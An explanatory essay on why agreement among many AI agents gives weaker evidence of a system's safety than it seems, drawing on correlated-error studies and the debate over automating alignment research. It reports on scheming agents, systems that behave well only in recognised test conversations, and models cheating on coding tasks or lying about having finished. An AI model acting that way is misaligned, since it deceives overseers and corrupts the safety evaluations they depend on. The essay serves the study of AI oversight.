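Suppose an agent reports "safe" 90% of the time when a system is safe and 30% of the time when it isn't. A "safe" report is then three times as likely if the system is safe, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds of safety (the chance that the system is safe divided by the chance that it isn't). If the agents' errors are independent, ten "safe" reports triple the odds ten times:

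3¹⁰ = 59,049

A company that started at even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

Now add a 5% chance that all ten agents share a flaw that makes them report "safe" whatever the system is like. They might all have used the same set of test conversations, for example, and the system might recognise those conversations and behave well in them. Then

P(ten "safe" reports | safe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.381

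P(ten "safe" reports | unsafe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.050

The ratio is about 7.6, so the chance that the system is unsafe is nearly 12%.

This can happen even if nobody misstates anything. Allowing for the flaw, each agent reports "safe" on 90.5% of safe systems and 33.5% of unsafe ones. If every report gave exactly those figures, a company that multiplied their ratios together would still get a factor of about 20,700, because the mistake is in multiplying them.

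| "Safe" reports, with none against | Factor if errors are independent | Factor with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | Factor with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 48 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 13 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 7 × 10²³ | 1.5 | 1.1 |

After about five reports, further agreement makes the company less sure that the system is safe. Even a safe system should get an unfavourable report about one time in ten, so fifty favourable ones in a row are more likely to come from the flaw. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime, and finds that even a low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests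 had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

One unfavourable report can therefore be reassuring. If nine agents report "safe" and one doesn't, the flaw in this example can't be present, and the odds of safety rise by a factor of about 2,800. But one unfavourable report may not rule out a real flaw, which may affect only seven of the ten agents, or make a "safe" report more likely without making it certain.

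### What agreement between models is worth

Researchers have measured how much language models' mistakes overlap, though mostly on short tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with 100 human annotations per item. The nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and their majority vote did not meaningfully beat the best single model. Weighting the votes differently couldn't help much, because the votes contained little more information to extract.

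*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models judging chatbot answers were worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In one comparison, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result in 79% of panels, while counting each pair of answers once did so in 52%.

A standard formula shows why adding judges stops helping. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they are worth about

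n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation between different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* was 0.24. At that level, ten judges are worth 3.2, a hundred are worth 4.0, and no number of them can be worth more than 4.2. Two models that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, which puts the limit below three.

If ten "safe" reports were worth 3.51 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by around 50 instead of 59,000. This conversion is rough, because an agent that spends a week on research can go wrong, and differ from other agents, in many more ways than a model that picks the better of two answers. Errors may remain correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models that share a developer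 or base architecture.

### A safety case that nobody meant to falsify

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed argument about where this could lead. It considers a plan to use AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would research the safety of the next, and people would hand over more of the work each time.

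Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming are in fact scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue in four steps that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

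They start from the claim that alignment research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it one. It is much harder to judge what an honesty test shows about how a future system will behave once it has real power. Researchers can't safely put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch, so they have to study substitutes, such as behaviour in tests or signals inside the model, and decide how much they can infer from these.

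Some errors will therefore survive review. If most researchers overrate a certain kind of test, agents trained on their judgements will learn to overrate it too, and reviewers who share the mistake will approve the result. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that errors are common, but they are weaker evidence that errors survive review, since the developers caught the ones they counted.

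The evidence in the reports is correlated. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten arguments fail. Papers can also be correlated because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training, or because their reviewers have the same biases.

Comparing the papers two at a time would miss some of these links. As an analogy, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they matched, any two of the three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once.

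In the last step, a person or agent combines the papers into one probability. If they treat correlated evidence as independent, the result will be overconfident, even when no individual paper is wrong and no one intended it.

Each step describes something that could happen, so the argument identifies a risk without estimating its size. The step about combining evidence is the most secure because it is mostly arithmetic. The argument depends more on the step about flawed judgement, since reviewers who could recognise a bad test would also stop agents from relying on it.

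### Are errors in AI research harder to find?

Human researchers also misjudge experiments and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents to do worse, and the evidence for those reasons varies.

The correlation between agents' errors is the best measured part of the argument. Models clearly make many of the same mistakes on short judging tasks. But the argument holds only if agents' errors are more correlated than those of human researchers, who attend the same conferences and read the same papers, and these measurements compare models only with one another. Agents' errors could also become correlated in a new way if agents begin to design the metrics that other agents try to improve, because a flaw in one metric would then spread to all the research that uses it.

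Optimising for approval by training on people's judgements removes only the errors that people notice. Wen and colleagues found signs of this in the experiments described earlier, although their set-up had flaws. The effect is plausible for whole research projects, but no one has measured it.

It also doesn't necessarily make the research worse. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training eliminates nine-tenths of the obvious errors, reviewers catch about 9 of the remaining 28 and miss about 19. The work has improved, even though the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 74% to 33%. A company that judged the work by how few errors its reviewers found would be too optimistic. Reviewers would miss more errors than before only if training also added subtle ones.

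AI research is already produced in large volume, judging by the measured numbers of agents at work, and that volume plausibly hides errors. Ten papers can be grouped in threes in 120 ways, and a thousand papers in about 166 million, so nobody could check every group of three for a shared assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't look for because they don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can read the name. Their prediction is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and many of the faults researchers have found in agents' papers so far are ones people make too, such as copying a number from the wrong row.

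The last reason is a conjecture that no one can test on current systems. Making a system safe when it is far more capable than people might require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers couldn't find the errors in such arguments at all.

### Why human science recovers from its mistakes

One objection is that science has always worked with flawed judgement and correlated evidence, and has made progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

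Bowkis and colleagues accept this and attribute the recovery to repeated testing. Repeated testing works well in physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test, but less well in psychology, where testing is harder. A field's reliability also does not always improve over time.

In 2015 two separate physics experiments, ATLAS and CMS, reported signs of a new particle that decayed into two photons. *Comment on “Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results”* (2021) gives this as an example of the anomalies that regularly prompt a lot of work and then fail to replicate with more data. The two teams agreed and both were wrong, but the mistake wasted only effort, and the next batch of data revealed it.

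Pfau's *Scalable oversight at Resolution* adds that independence matters as well as repetition. Human groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, whereas a field staffed by one model, or a few closely related ones, could repeat an experiment many times without anyone questioning the assumption behind it. Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, was replying to an optimistic essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

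In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication corrects for luck, as when a report gives only the best of 20 runs, but ten replications that use the same faulty test will all have the same flaw. Leike's stronger argument is that the first automated researchers will be about as capable as human ones, so experts will be able to understand their work, and that the change looks gradual enough for safeguards to keep pace. People who check the important results during that period could notice a shared error and correct for it. But Leike acknowledges that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

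Pfau doubts that anyone could separate out the fuzzy judgements and check only those. Even an agent writing ordinary code chooses what to plot and which patterns to mention. Many of these choices probably don't matter, but a reviewer would have to know which ones do matter.

### Better calibration, more variety, less trust

Agents may turn out to be better than people at combining evidence, but good results on single questions wouldn't establish this. Suppose an agent gives each of ten predictions a 90% chance, and over many such sets nine in ten predictions come true. The agent is calibrated on single predictions, but the chance that all ten come true is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they always succeed or fail as a group. To test whether the agent accounts for such dependence, researchers would have to score it on groups of related events. Bowkis and colleagues list this test as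 future work. They also expect agents trained on flawed human judgements to inherit the flaws.

More varied evidence would help, provided that the methods behind it don't share the same possible flaws. If five of the ten "safe" reports rely on test conversations and five on signals inside the model, and each method has an independent 5% chance of a flaw, the ten reports multiply the odds by 136 instead of 7.6. With five such methods and two reports from each, the factor is about 8,100.

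These gains shrink quickly if a flaw could still affect every method. An additional 1% chance of such a flaw cuts the two-method factor from 136 to 30 and the five-method factor from 8,100 to 37. Using models from different developers is only a partial remedy for the same reason, since the panel of nine came from seven families. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing engineering techniques that map which evidence depends on which assumptions, but a map can include only the dependencies somebody has thought of. An agent could instead pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to map, but the conclusion would then depend on which papers it picked.

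Debate doesn't obviously solve the problem either, because it tests disputed claims one at a time. A safety assessment combines many probabilities, and the overall estimate could be wrong even if each one is reasonable.

To allow for a flaw that all the reports share, a company has to limit how much they can raise its confidence in total. People may distrust AI research enough to avoid overconfidence, in which case they would learn less from it than its volume suggests but wouldn't be misled. This is a reasonable guess about how cautious readers behave, but giving each report less weight doesn't limit the combined effect of many reports. If a company let each "safe" report raise the odds by only a fifth, ten reports would raise them by a factor of 6.2, close to the correct 7.6, but a hundred would raise them by a factor of 83 million.

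### Decisions that cannot be reversed

How much this matters depends on what a wrong decision costs. If releasing a safe system gains g and releasing an unsafe one loses L, release is worthwhile when

P(unsafe) < g ÷ (g + L)

Suppose an unsafe release would lose only five times what a safe one gains, because the company could withdraw the system and repair the damage. The limit is then about 17%, and the company should release the system whether it believes the careless estimate of 1 in 59,000 or the careful one of 12%. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the limit is 0.1%, and the company would release the system only if it believed the careless estimate.

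Adopting a new training method is usually a decision of the first kind. If ten faithful comparisons all used the test data with copied examples, the next team to try the method on fresh data will find out and can go back to the baseline. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that most work on making AI more capable has feedback like this. A developer can test a trading agent with imaginary money, then with a little real money, learning from each stage. In medicine, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but provides little evidence about its effects on patients. Giving it to patients provides much more, but may kill them. For a system that might cause a catastrophe, the most direct test would involve letting the catastrophe happen.

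Not all alignment research is in that position. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about the parts that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and proposes doing much of that work first so that it can help with the conceptual parts.

The company can also test for a shared flaw by giving the ten agents a system that it knows to be unsafe. If the flaw is present, all ten will report "safe", which would otherwise happen only about six times in a million. One such trial would be almost enough to tell whether the agents share a flaw, provided that the flaw affects both systems alike.

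The agents could pass the trial and still be wrong about the release, because the known system may be unlike the new one. For example, a less capable system might fail to recognise test conversations that a more capable one would recognise. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point, that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. How far those tests carry over depends on how large the step is from one system to the next, which Griffin names as one of the main points of disagreement. A reader of Griffin's note replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, and that more frequent releases have made the steps smaller.
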